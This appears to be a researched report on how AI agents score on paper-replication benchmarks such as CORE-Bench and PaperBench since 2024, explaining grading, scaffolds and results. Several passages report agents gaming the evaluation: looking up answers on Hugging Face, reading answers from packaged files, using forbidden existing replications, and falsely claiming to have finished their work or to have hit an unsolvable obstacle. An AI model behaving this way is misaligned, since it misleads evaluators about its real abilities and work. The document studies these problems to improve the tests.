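# Reported performance of AI agents on machine-learning paper replication benchmarks since 2024

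## What the benchmarks ask and how a score is made

In a replication benchmark, an AI system receives a published machine-learning paper and must reproduce its results. Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A typical paper describes a method, compares it with older methods on a few datasets and reports the results in tables, so another team can in principle repeat the experiments and check the numbers.

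Human researchers often fail to reproduce machine-learning papers. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to do so. Only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data were completely reproducible. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an effort that Raff described in 2019, which reproduced the results of 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. An agent that could reproduce papers reliably would be useful to authors, reviewers and journals.

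AI companies also have a safety reason to measure how well agents replicate papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench* at OpenAI and proposed it as a measure of model autonomy for the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. They argue that agents able to replicate research could speed up machine-learning progress, possibly producing new systems faster than people can assess their risks.

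### The work of replicating a paper

A replicator first has to read the paper to work out which experiments support its main claim and find the dataset, model size, training length and success measure for each one. Papers often leave out some of this information. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of their 100 papers would take, but only 20 papers gave the figure directly, so they had to estimate the rest.

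The replicator next installs the software and downloads the datasets and any trained models the method builds on. Research code depends on many software libraries, and Siegel and colleagues list several problems this causes: the original researchers do not state which versions they used, the replicator's machine has a different type of processor, or an old library does not work on new hardware.

If the authors released no code, the replicator then writes code for the method from its description, for the older methods the paper compares it to, and for measuring the results. Next, the replicator runs the experiments, usually on a GPU, the chip that does the heavy arithmetic of machine learning. A run may take minutes or days, and a mistake may show up only at the end.

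Last, the replicator compares the new results with the published ones. One paper in RECLAIM, for example, reports that its method correctly classifies 79.42% of the images in a standard test set. Training involves chance, so a faithful replication will rarely produce exactly that figure, and every benchmark has to define how close a result must be. Starace and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes a human expert at least several days.

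### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "replication" and "reproduction" for at least three different tasks, so neither word alone identifies the task. Salunkhe and colleagues, for instance, write "reproduce" whether or not a paper comes with code.

*Rerunning released code* means obtaining a paper's results with its published code and data. The agent installs the software, finds the right command, runs it and reads the output, but does not have to implement the method. CORE-Bench and *SUPER* (2024) both test this. A typical task in *SUPER* is to run a single experiment from a research repository, with no GPU and at most ten minutes of computing.

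*Replication from scratch* means writing the code from the paper alone, running it and obtaining the results. PaperBench sets this task for 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. RECLAIM covers both kinds of work, since its agents may use any materials released for each paper.

PaperBench Code-Dev is a shorter version of replication from scratch, which Starace and colleagues offer for research groups that cannot afford the full test. The grader judges whether the agent's code looks like a correct implementation, without running it or requiring experimental results. Later work has used this version. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, includes results on a small subset of Code-Dev, with a limit of one hour per attempt for PaperBench's own agents.

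### Models, agents, scaffolds and judges

The *model* in these tests is a language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot install a library or start a training run by itself. It becomes an *agent* when other software lets it use tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats over many steps until the task is finished.

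The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools, manages what stays in the model's limited memory, and contains the rule for when to stop. Products such as Claude Code and Codex are also called harnesses. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes between "harness" and "scaffold", but many engineers, including those at Anthropic, use the words interchangeably. Anthropic's engineers point out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and its scaffold together.

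PaperBench came with two scaffolds that differ only slightly. BasicAgent gives the model a tool for ending its attempt at any time. IterativeAgent has no such tool and repeatedly prompts the model to take only the next step until time runs out. A model combined with BasicAgent is a different agent from the same model combined with IterativeAgent, even when both work on the same paper.

A *judge* is a language model that grades the agent's work. Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, includes a reimplementation of *PaperBench* with separate settings for the agent's model and the judge. Its maintainers advise users to keep the same judge when they compare agents, because changing the judge alone could change the score.

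### A PaperBench attempt from start to finish

The agent begins in an isolated computing environment that holds the paper, a file of instructions and an addendum. The PaperBench team wrote the addendum, which contains clarifications from the paper's authors and says which parts of the paper, if any, are out of scope. Experiments that appear only in the appendix are also out of scope. In their experiments, Starace and colleagues also gave the agent internet access, an account with the model-sharing site Hugging Face and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, since some papers involve experiments on such services.

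The agent does not see the rubric, which lists the grading requirements, so it has to infer from the paper what matters. It also may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication of the paper. Each paper has a blacklist of websites, and Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for those sites. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those runs' scores to zero.

PaperBench sets no limit on time or computing power. Its designers only encourage other researchers to report what they used, so two published scores may come from agents that had quite different resources. In the designers' main experiment, each agent had up to 12 hours and one Nvidia A10, a modest GPU for AI research. Time lost to failed calls to the model did not count toward the 12 hours.

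The agent's final *submission* is a folder containing all of its code, a short description of what it achieved, and a script called `reproduce.sh` that must run everything needed to regenerate the results. The committed files may not exceed 1 GB, so the agent is supposed to submit source code without large trained models.

The graders then copy the submission to a fresh machine, again with an A10, and run the script. Starace and colleagues limited each run to 12 hours, but no script needed that long. The average run took 5.5 minutes, which is very short for a set of machine-learning experiments. Each run produces a log and any result files the script creates.

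This step separates results the code can generate from numbers an agent merely saved during its attempt. But a program that prints a figure copied from the paper would also print it on the fresh machine, and Starace and colleagues say they cannot yet rule out loopholes in the grading.

The last step is grading, which uses a rubric structured as a tree. The top level is the replication of the whole paper, the next level is the paper's main contributions, and the levels below cover progressively narrower parts. The judge grades the requirements at the bottom, called *leaves*, one at a time as pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, of three types. The instructions to the agent illustrate these types with a toy paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's.

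| Leaf type | Question for the judge | Evidence, besides the documentation and `reproduce.sh` | What passes in the toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the code contain a correct implementation? | Source code | A program that counts the r's |
| Execution | Did the script carry out this step successfully? | Source code and log | The script ran the program |
| Result Match | Does the outcome agree with the paper? | Log and result files | The result file contains the number 3 |

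Real leaves are more demanding. One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. One of its Code Development leaves requires code that generates and grades a certain model's predictions on a named test set. An Execution leaf requires that the script has evaluated one version of the forecasting method on every combination of model and dataset in one of the paper's tables. A Result Match leaf requires the recorded scores to show that removing one term from the method makes the forecasts worse on average. This last leaf requires only the direction of the effect, not an exact figure, and the agent's instructions likewise allow a reasonable margin of error around the paper's general trends.

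A submission without a `reproduce.sh` fails every Execution and Result Match leaf automatically. It can still pass Code Development leaves.

### From leaves to a percentage

Each leaf scores 1 if the judge passes it and 0 otherwise. Every item in the tree also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the items beside it. The score of a parent is the weighted mean of its children. If a parent has k children with scores s₁ to sₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, then

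parent score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The calculation continues up the tree, and the number at the top is the paper's score. The benchmark score is the unweighted mean of the 20 paper scores. In their main experiment, Starace and colleagues ran each agent three times on every paper and averaged the runs.

Each paper contributes one twentieth of the total, regardless of how many leaves its rubric has. The longest rubric has 1,963 leaves and the shortest has 69. The published counts add up to 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and 566 Result Match leaves, but how much each type affects the score depends on the weights in each tree.

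Suppose a paper's rubric has ten leaves of equal weight directly under the top of the tree, with five for Code Development, two for Execution and three for Result Match. An agent passes four of the five code leaves, but its script crashes on the fresh machine, so it passes nothing else. Its *full score*, which counts all three types of leaf, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Under Code-Dev, the graders skip the fresh run, and the judge looks only at the five code leaves. The agent passed four of them, so its *Code-Dev score* is 80%. The submission is the same, but the score doubles because Code-Dev drops half of the requirements.

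If the agent repairs its script, passes both Execution leaves and matches one result, its full score rises from 40% to 70% while its Code-Dev score stays at 80%. The full score also depends on how the leaves are weighted. If each Result Match leaf in the original example counted double, the total weight would be 13 instead of 10, and the four code leaves the agent passed would earn a full score of about 31%.

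Starace and colleagues note that a rubric could consist of Result Match leaves alone, since replication means matching the results. They added the other two types to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. A full score of 40% therefore does not mean that the agent replicated 40% of the papers, or even 40% of the results, and the agent in the example obtained none of the results.

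CORE-Bench and RECLAIM have stricter rules for success. An agent passes a CORE-Bench task only if it answers every question about the code's output correctly, within a range that Siegel and colleagues derived from their own three runs. In RECLAIM, an agent succeeds on a paper if it runs an experiment itself and obtains one result that the researchers chose beforehand, within a stated tolerance. This corresponds to at least 8 out of 10 points from the judge. The agent with the crashed script would fail under this rule, however good its code was. On both benchmarks, the success rate is the percentage of tasks that the agent passed.

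## Rerunning released code, 2024 to 2026

Agents have scored highest when rerunning a paper's released code. In September 2024 the best agent passed about a fifth of the tasks on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. By June 2026 one agent had passed every task in a corrected version. Better models account for only part of that rise, because researchers also changed the scaffold, fixed the grading and replaced some of the tasks.

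### The first measurements

Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. They took the papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code and data together with the software needed to run them. The site held 5,090 such packages, and the team kept only those that met ten conditions. For example, the code had to finish in under 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command and give nearly the same results each time. The team also confirmed that every package they kept ran on their own machines, so each task has a solution.

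Each paper has one task at each of three levels, for a total of 270. The questions about a paper are the same at every level, but the agent gets less help as the level rises.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | Best accuracy, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.00% |
| Medium | The code and a Dockerfile, a recipe for setting up the right software automatically | Run the given command, then find the answers | 57.78% |
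| Hard | The code and the authors' README file of instructions | Install the software, work out the command, run it, then find the answers | 21.48% |

GPT-4o achieved all three accuracies with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, averaged over three runs on the 45 papers reserved for testing. Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Agent from AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, by adding hints for each level and a check on the format of the answer file. Unmodified AutoGPT passed only 6.7% of the Hard tasks with the same model.

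Accuracy barely fell from Easy to Medium but dropped by more than half from Medium to Hard, so most of the extra difficulty came from installing the software and finding the right command. Agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's accuracy on Hard only from 26% to 31% on the 45 papers set aside for development.

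CORE-Agent with GPT-4o also had trouble reading results, especially from figures. On the Easy level, where the code has already been run, it correctly answered 88% of the questions about text but only 59% of those about figures.

CORE-Bench is only partly about machine learning. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts 18 computer science papers among the 45 test papers, and computer science is broader than machine learning. About half of the test papers use R, a language for statistics, and the rest use Python. Siegel and colleagues found that agents did much better on Python tasks and on computer science papers, so the 21% may understate how well the 2024 agent handled machine-learning code.

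*SUPER*, also from September 2024, draws all its tasks from machine-learning and language-processing research. Its designers chose obscure repositories, with a median of 14 GitHub stars. Many of the 45 main tasks also change the original experiment, for instance by asking the agent to train on a dataset that the repository does not mention. Hired experts solved each task to provide the correct answers.

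The best agent, GPT-4o with a scaffold designed for fixing software bugs, scored 16.3% on these SUPER tasks. The score is the average share of requested values that the agent reported to within 0.01. It therefore includes partial credit, which CORE-Bench does not give, so the two benchmarks' scores measure slightly different things. SUPER also records signs of progress, such as a message that training has finished. The agent's runs produced 36.8% of these, so some runs got well into an experiment without reaching the correct numbers.

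To find out which steps caused the failures, SUPER removed one part of an expert's solution at a time and asked the agent to fill the gap. The best agent solved 46.1% of these 152 smaller problems. Its accuracy was 73% on making code run without a GPU, 61% on fixing an error, 54% on resolving a conflict between software versions, 38% on setting up an experiment's options and 27% on preparing data.

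The designers suggest that a specific error message makes a problem easier to solve. When loading a new dataset, the agent has no such clue and must read the repository to learn how it handles data. Agents often guessed instead, sometimes calling a script with an option that did not exist, such as `n_examples=10`.

### The 2025 models on one scaffold

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) became the official home of CORE-Bench Hard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier tests seldom ran several models with the same scaffold, which made the models hard to compare. HAL therefore ran many models with each of two scaffolds, a general one and CORE-Agent. Its CORE-Agent page lists 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting, all tested on the same 45 Hard tasks. The table below shows some of the stronger ones, ordered by model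 release date.

| Model and reasoning setting | Release in 2025 | Accuracy with CORE-Agent | Cost of all 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 35.6% | $73 |
| GPT-4.1 | April | 33.3% | $107 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | May | 33.3% | $100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 51.1% | $412 |
| GPT-5, medium | August | 26.7% | $32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | September | 44.4% | $92 |
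| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 42.2% | $169 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high | November | 40.0% | $87 |

Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February, beat GPT-5, from August, and Opus 4.1 scored highest even though Anthropic released Opus 4.5 three months later. More reasoning did not reliably help either. The high reasoning setting raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 37.8% to 44.4% but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 42.2%. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons across the nine benchmarks on HAL.

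Chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Each of the 45 tasks is worth 2.2 percentage points, and HAL ran nearly every combination only once. Opus 4.1 passed 23 tasks, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 65%. That range includes the scores of Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The rise from 21% in 2024 to 51% in 2025 may not be due to better models alone. HAL's CORE-Agent has the same name as the 2024 scaffold but uses a different software library, Hugging Face's smolagents. The Opus 4.1 run also cost about $9 per task, more than twice the limit Siegel and colleagues set.

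### Why researchers declared CORE-Bench solved

Late in November 2025, HAL published a 42% score for Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then contacted the team with a much better result from Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On 3 December the team confirmed his result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. With Claude Code, the same model scored 78% under the automatic grader, nearly double its score with CORE-Agent.

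Carlini had also found correct answers that the grader rejected. Several of these errors came from the range of accepted answers that Siegel and colleagues had derived from their three runs. It is a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. If the three results have mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula for this range is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s

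This range is wide when results vary between runs, but if all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. The grader then marks an answer wrong even if it differs only in a distant decimal place because another computer rounds differently. Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so this problem could affect many of the numerical questions.

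Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the reasonable readings. In some tasks, the agent used a valid method that the designers had not expected. The HAL team checked the affected answers by hand and marked eight tasks as correct. They removed another task because its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. After these changes, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 95%, failing 2 of the 44 remaining tasks.

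Few of these errors had mattered earlier, when the best agents passed about 20% of the tasks, because most attempts failed long before producing an answer to grade. The HAL team concluded that automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark and that the rest needed human checks.

The 95% is not directly comparable with the other scores on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard because it is the only one checked by hand. The other agents have automatic scores, some of which might also rise after a human check. The corrections that the team described were to answers wrongly marked as failures, so they could only raise the score. Finding answers wrongly marked as correct required a different kind of check.

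### The corrected benchmark

Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom also work on HAL, carried out that check. They used a language model to search the logs of strong agents for suspicious steps, then read the flagged logs themselves. They looked for correct work marked wrong and for answers marked correct even though the agent had not reproduced the result.

A review of the 45 tasks found errors in 15, including seven with faulty grading and four that no agent could solve. In 20 tasks, including four of those with errors, an agent could get the right answer with little or no rerunning of the code, often because a file in the package already contained the answer. One task required the label of the blue line in a graph, which an agent could guess because the plotting software always uses its colors in the same order. Another required a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a spreadsheet.

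Kapoor and colleagues had seen similar behavior in 2025 in logs from CORE-Bench and three other benchmarks. Many agents took shortcuts, such as looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face.

To make CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten. The new version has 39 tasks, 13 of them from computer science, and its grader also tolerates small rounding differences.

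Scores stayed high after these changes. Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks, and five other runs passed 38, or 97.4%. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7%, down from 95% on the old benchmark. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance, so shortcuts probably explain only a small part of the earlier score.

The new results include a fairer test of progress between models than the 2025 leaderboard, because Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models with the same version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, at the same reasoning setting. They also tested these agents on 19 tasks from a different mix of fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science.

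| Model, medium reasoning, with Codex CLI | CORE-Bench v1.1 (39 tasks) | Different mix of fields (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 89.5% |

On v1.1, the number of passes rose from 33 for GPT-5 to 38 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests a real but modest improvement from a high starting point. GPT-5 had scored only 26.7% on the old benchmark with CORE-Agent, so the low scores of 2025 are a poor guide to what that year's models could do with other agent software.

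The second column shows no clear trend, and its highest and lowest scores differ by two tasks. But all 12 Codex CLI runs on the new fields, including those with other settings of GPT-5.4, scored at least 84.2%. The agents' skill evidently extends beyond the papers developers had been testing them on since 2024.

These scores may be slightly too high. The team revised an initial pool of 30 tasks in two rounds. In the second round, they examined the tasks that these same 12 runs had failed, removed five as faulty and regraded one. They had reasons for each change, but because they checked only failures, they would have missed any faulty tasks that the agents passed.

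Nadgir and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its five best agents have statistically indistinguishable accuracies. To test this, they compare the gap between the first and fifth agents with a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two accuracies and n is the number of tasks. On v1.1 the gap is 2.6 percentage points against a margin of 12.4, and on the new fields it is 10.5 points against a margin of 28.8. The formula divides by the square root of n instead of n, so 39 tasks count as about six and 19 as about four. Such a cautious test can show that these benchmarks no longer rank the leading agents, but not that the agents are equally good.

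### Differences between agents with similar accuracy

Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning both scored 97.4% with Codex CLI, but the GPT-5.3-Codex run cost about 60% less. The amount of text a model processes does not predict cost well, because companies charge different prices and some scaffolds save money by reusing text the model has already processed.

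Time limits also differed. Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. The longer limit may have helped Opus 4.6 reach 100% with CORE-Agent. With Claude Code, the same model scored 92.3%, and in one failed attempt it computed the correct value but ran out of time before submitting it.

To measure reliability, the researchers ran each of the five OpenAI models another five times. The more accurate models gave more consistent results on the same task, partly because an agent that passes nearly everything has little room to vary.

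After each attempt, the researchers also asked the agent how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the attempts but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No agent's ratings distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so the ratings would not help a user decide which results to check.

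The researchers also sorted 56 failures from ten of the runs by cause. In 18 cases, the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity. For example, one agent calculated all four values from an analysis of drug data and then submitted the wrong one. Another 17 attempts ran out of time, mostly after repeated failed repairs, and six failed outright because of missing or incompatible software. These proportions depend on the choice of scaffolds, since 14 of the 18 wrong-quantity failures came from CORE-Agent.

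Agents succeeded in 95.2% of attempts when they repaired the released code directly, compared with 67.8% when they wrote their own version. In one task, a program crashed because the path to its working folder was too long for one of the computer's communication channels. Several agents found the cause, changed one setting and finished the run.

On the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, the difference was about the same, 96% against 68% for rewriting. This suggests that rewriting doesn't look worse merely because agents choose it for harder tasks.

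### What a score near 100% establishes

A score near 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1 is good evidence that an agent can take a working research package, install its dependencies, run the relevant code and report a requested result. In 2024 agents usually failed at this. The skill also carries over to several fields outside the original benchmark, as long as the packages are similar.

Each task asks for only a few results, and an agent may skip the parts of the code that do not affect them, so the score does not mean that the agent reproduced whole papers. Nadgir and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that agents had passed by skipping code, as long as the agent still computed the answer correctly.

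The grader compares the agent's answer with the output of the released code, so if the code contains a mistake, an agent passes by reproducing it. Siegel and colleagues did not set out to test whether the numbers printed in the papers are right. The score also doesn't give direct evidence about replication from scratch.

Most published code has not been screened the way CORE-Bench's was. The benchmark would have excluded an experiment that takes a week to train or a repository with no instructions. Nadgir and colleagues also had people try to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, with and without an agent's help. They chose papers with available code and data that seemed likely to run in under 45 minutes, but did not require earlier confirmation that the results were reproducible. For at least one paper, no attempt produced a usable result.

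## Replicating papers without their code

Agents score much lower when they have to write the code themselves. When OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025, the best agent in the main experiment scored 21.0% on the full benchmark. About a year later, researchers outside OpenAI tested newer agents on the same 20 papers, and the best scored 33.73%. The two tests used different judges, hardware and time limits, so the 13-point difference is only a rough measure of progress.

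Between the two tests, OpenAI reported PaperBench results for several of its own models. It gave percentages in the text for the first few, and for later models it published charts with short comments on which model scored highest.

### The first six models

Starace and colleagues tested six models with BasicAgent, using three runs per paper. The agents could use a command line, run Python, browse the web and search long files. When a model's memory was nearly full, BasicAgent deleted older messages but kept the instructions.

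| Model | Developer | Full score with BasicAgent | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Anthropic | 21.0% | 0.8 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | OpenAI | 13.2% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 6.0% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.1% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.2% | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | OpenAI | 2.6% | 0.2 |

The team also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but could not finish the runs because of Anthropic's rate limits. The table therefore leaves out a newer model that might have scored higher than all six listed.

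The standard errors are small because they cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same papers. Another 20 papers could have produced a noticeably different average. For a rough estimate of that uncertainty, the paper scores can stand in for a random sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the 20 papers have a standard deviation of about 8.9 percentage points, which gives

standard error = 8.9 / √20 ≈ 2.0 points

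This is more than twice the published figure of 0.8. Claude's lead over o1 still looks reliable, since Claude scored higher on 15 of the 20 papers.

The paper-by-paper scores for Claude in the appendix average 19.8%, about a percentage point below the 21.0% in the main table. The appendix and the main table agree for o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Claude's average score per paper ranged from 5.4% to 41.4%. Its lowest average was on a paper about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and its highest was on a paper about inferring a simulator's settings from its output. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 36.4% on the simulator paper and 4.4% on the other 19, so the simulator paper accounted for about 30% of its total score.

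Results also varied widely between runs on the same paper. R1's three attempts at the simulator paper scored 32.7%, 21.2% and 55.2%. Starace and colleagues therefore advise running each agent several times.

The ten runs that broke the rule against using existing replications all came from the weaker agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash had six, DeepSeek-R1 three and GPT-4o one. Setting these runs to zero therefore did not affect the scores of Claude and o1.

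Starace and colleagues chose papers that were practical to replicate, so impractical choices do not explain the low scores. They excluded papers that needed several connected machines, new data from human participants or closed models such as GPT-4, and required each paper to contain enough detail for a replication from scratch. They then contacted authors about 42 papers, and 20 agreed to help write the rubrics.

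A score of 100% may not be a realistic target. The team does not expect even the original authors' code to earn it, because that code often contains bugs or covers only some of the experiments. The machine-learning PhDs who attempted a few of the papers did better than the agents but also fell well short of 100%.

### How the first agents failed

Starace and colleagues read several of the agents' logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either to have finished the whole replication or to have met a problem it could not solve.

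Models stopped early even though BasicAgent's prompt instructed them to keep improving their work until the time limit expired. They usually justified this by claiming that their task was only a partial replication.

The designers had already tried to prevent this. In early trials on a few papers, models often described a plan for replicating the paper without writing any code. Some did not read the whole paper, and o1 tended to put all its code into one very long message and submit it at once. The team therefore rewrote the prompt and renamed the "submit" tool "end task", so that models would use it only when they had finished.

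Early stopping was only part of the problem. When the team switched to IterativeAgent, which prevents it, the scores of o1 and o3-mini rose but Claude's fell.

None of the agents worked out how best to use their 12 hours. They could write sensible plans with many steps but failed to carry them out. Their final scripts ran very briefly on average, so few submissions can have contained anything close to a paper's full set of experiments. The agents earned most of their points for code and almost none for matching the published results.

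o3-mini often struggled to use its tools, which helps explain why it scored lower than GPT-4o, an older model without the same training in step-by-step reasoning.

Starace and colleagues presented these scores as a first baseline and expected better scaffolds to raise them. The 21% therefore reflects early-2025 models running in one simple scaffold.

### OpenAI's system cards in 2025

OpenAI continued to use PaperBench in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It is one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI development. A model reaches the "High" threshold in this category if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

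| Model or product | Date of card | Papers | Reasoning effort | Web browsing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 20, with no subset mentioned | High | Off | o4-mini 24%, o3 18% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | High | Tested off and on | Similar to o3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | High | Off | Highest among OpenAI's models |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 10 | High | Off | One point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
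| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 10 | Extra high | Off | New highest among OpenAI's models |

All of these are scores for a single attempt at each paper, not the best of several.

In the April card, OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored one point higher than o1, which puts o1 at 23%. This is ten points more than o1 scored with BasicAgent in the PaperBench paper, published the same month. OpenAI does not name the scaffold in this part of the card, but o1 scored close to 23% with IterativeAgent, so a different scaffold is a likely explanation.

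It is less clear why o3 scored 18%, below both o1 and the smaller o4-mini. On another test in the same card, in which models reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees, o3 came first with 44% and o4-mini second with 39%. Skill at making defined changes to existing code evidently did not lead directly to a higher PaperBench score.

From July 2025, OpenAI used PaperBench-10, a subset of the ten PaperBench papers that need less than 10 GB of external data. Scores on this subset are not directly comparable with the April scores, because the same agent can have a different average on ten papers than on all 20.

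OpenAI first used the subset to test ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools on a user's behalf. The agent scored about the same as o3, and browsing gave it no advantage even though the papers' code is available online.

OpenAI turned browsing off in its other tests because agents could find information about the papers on the web, but this does not remove anything a model learned about them in training. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were unlikely to have memorized the original code, because the papers were recent, but warned that memorization could inflate the scores of later models. The 20 papers have stayed the same, so the risk has grown with each generation of models.

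In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had the highest PaperBench score of any of its models. OpenAI described the gains across its self-improvement tests as modest and concluded that GPT-5 did not reach the High threshold.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, then took first place. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point lower. This gap is almost no evidence of which model is better at replication. With ten papers, a ten-point change on a single paper moves the average by one point, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three attempts at one PaperBench paper had differed by as much as 26 points.

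OpenAI's standard way of calculating confidence intervals does not solve this problem. It resamples a model's attempts at each task, which captures the variation between attempts but not all of the variation between tasks. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.2 card that the intervals can be too narrow when a test has very few tasks.

GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than both models later in December, and OpenAI called the result a new upper bound among its models. OpenAI ran it at extra high reasoning effort, compared with high effort in the GPT-5.2 card, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

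Other tests in the same card showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2-Codex matched GPT-5.2 on the code changes made by OpenAI's employees. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex's overall self-improvement ability similar to GPT-5.2's and again concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold.

The two Codex models may have had an advantage on long tasks because they can keep working after their memory fills up, using a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI credits compaction with improving their results on long cybersecurity tests. It would plausibly also help with replications that last many hours, although OpenAI does not attribute the PaperBench scores to it.

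The comments in the cards show that OpenAI's best score on these ten papers rose at least twice after GPT-5. They include no percentages for models after o4-mini, so the size of the increase can't be calculated from them.

### A test on all 20 papers in 2026

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported full scores for three newer models on all 20 papers. The team, which includes researchers at Renmin University of China, published it in April 2026 and has since revised it.

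Each agent had 24 hours per paper, twice as long as in the 2025 experiment, and one Nvidia H20 GPU, which has about four times the memory of the A10 used in that experiment. Chen and colleagues followed PaperBench's grading procedure but used GPT-5.4 as the judge, whereas Starace and colleagues had used o3-mini.

| Model | Scaffold | Full score | Average cost of running the agent, per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
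| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 33.73% | $12.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | 30.52% | $15.67 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning effort | Codex | 29.45% | $33.05 |

The two highest scores come from the team that designed AiScientist, the scaffold used to achieve them. The team included Codex as a reference point. Codex differs from their agents in both model and scaffold, so the comparison does not show that GLM-5 is a better model than GPT-5.5. GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about ten points lower in PaperBench's original scaffolds than in AiScientist.

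The team designed AiScientist around a difficulty that is much greater when replicating a paper from scratch than when rerunning its code. An agent may learn that something is wrong only after hours of coding and training. The cause could be a misread sentence in the paper, a data error, wrong training settings or a machine fault, and several of these can occur together. To find the cause, the agent needs to know what it has already tried and why.

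AiScientist divides the work among several agents that use the same model. One agent coordinates specialists that read the paper, set priorities, write code or run experiments. The specialists save their plans, notes and results in shared files so that later agents can check what earlier ones tried. The coordinator sees only short summaries and an index of the files, which keeps its memory from filling up with details.

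Agents can add to the files that record experiments and code changes but cannot overwrite them. Older versions of plans and analyses remain available in case an agent needs to return to an earlier decision.

Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' steps by type of work. Codex used far fewer steps than the other agents and still came within about four points of the top score, so taking more steps was not enough by itself to produce a better replication.

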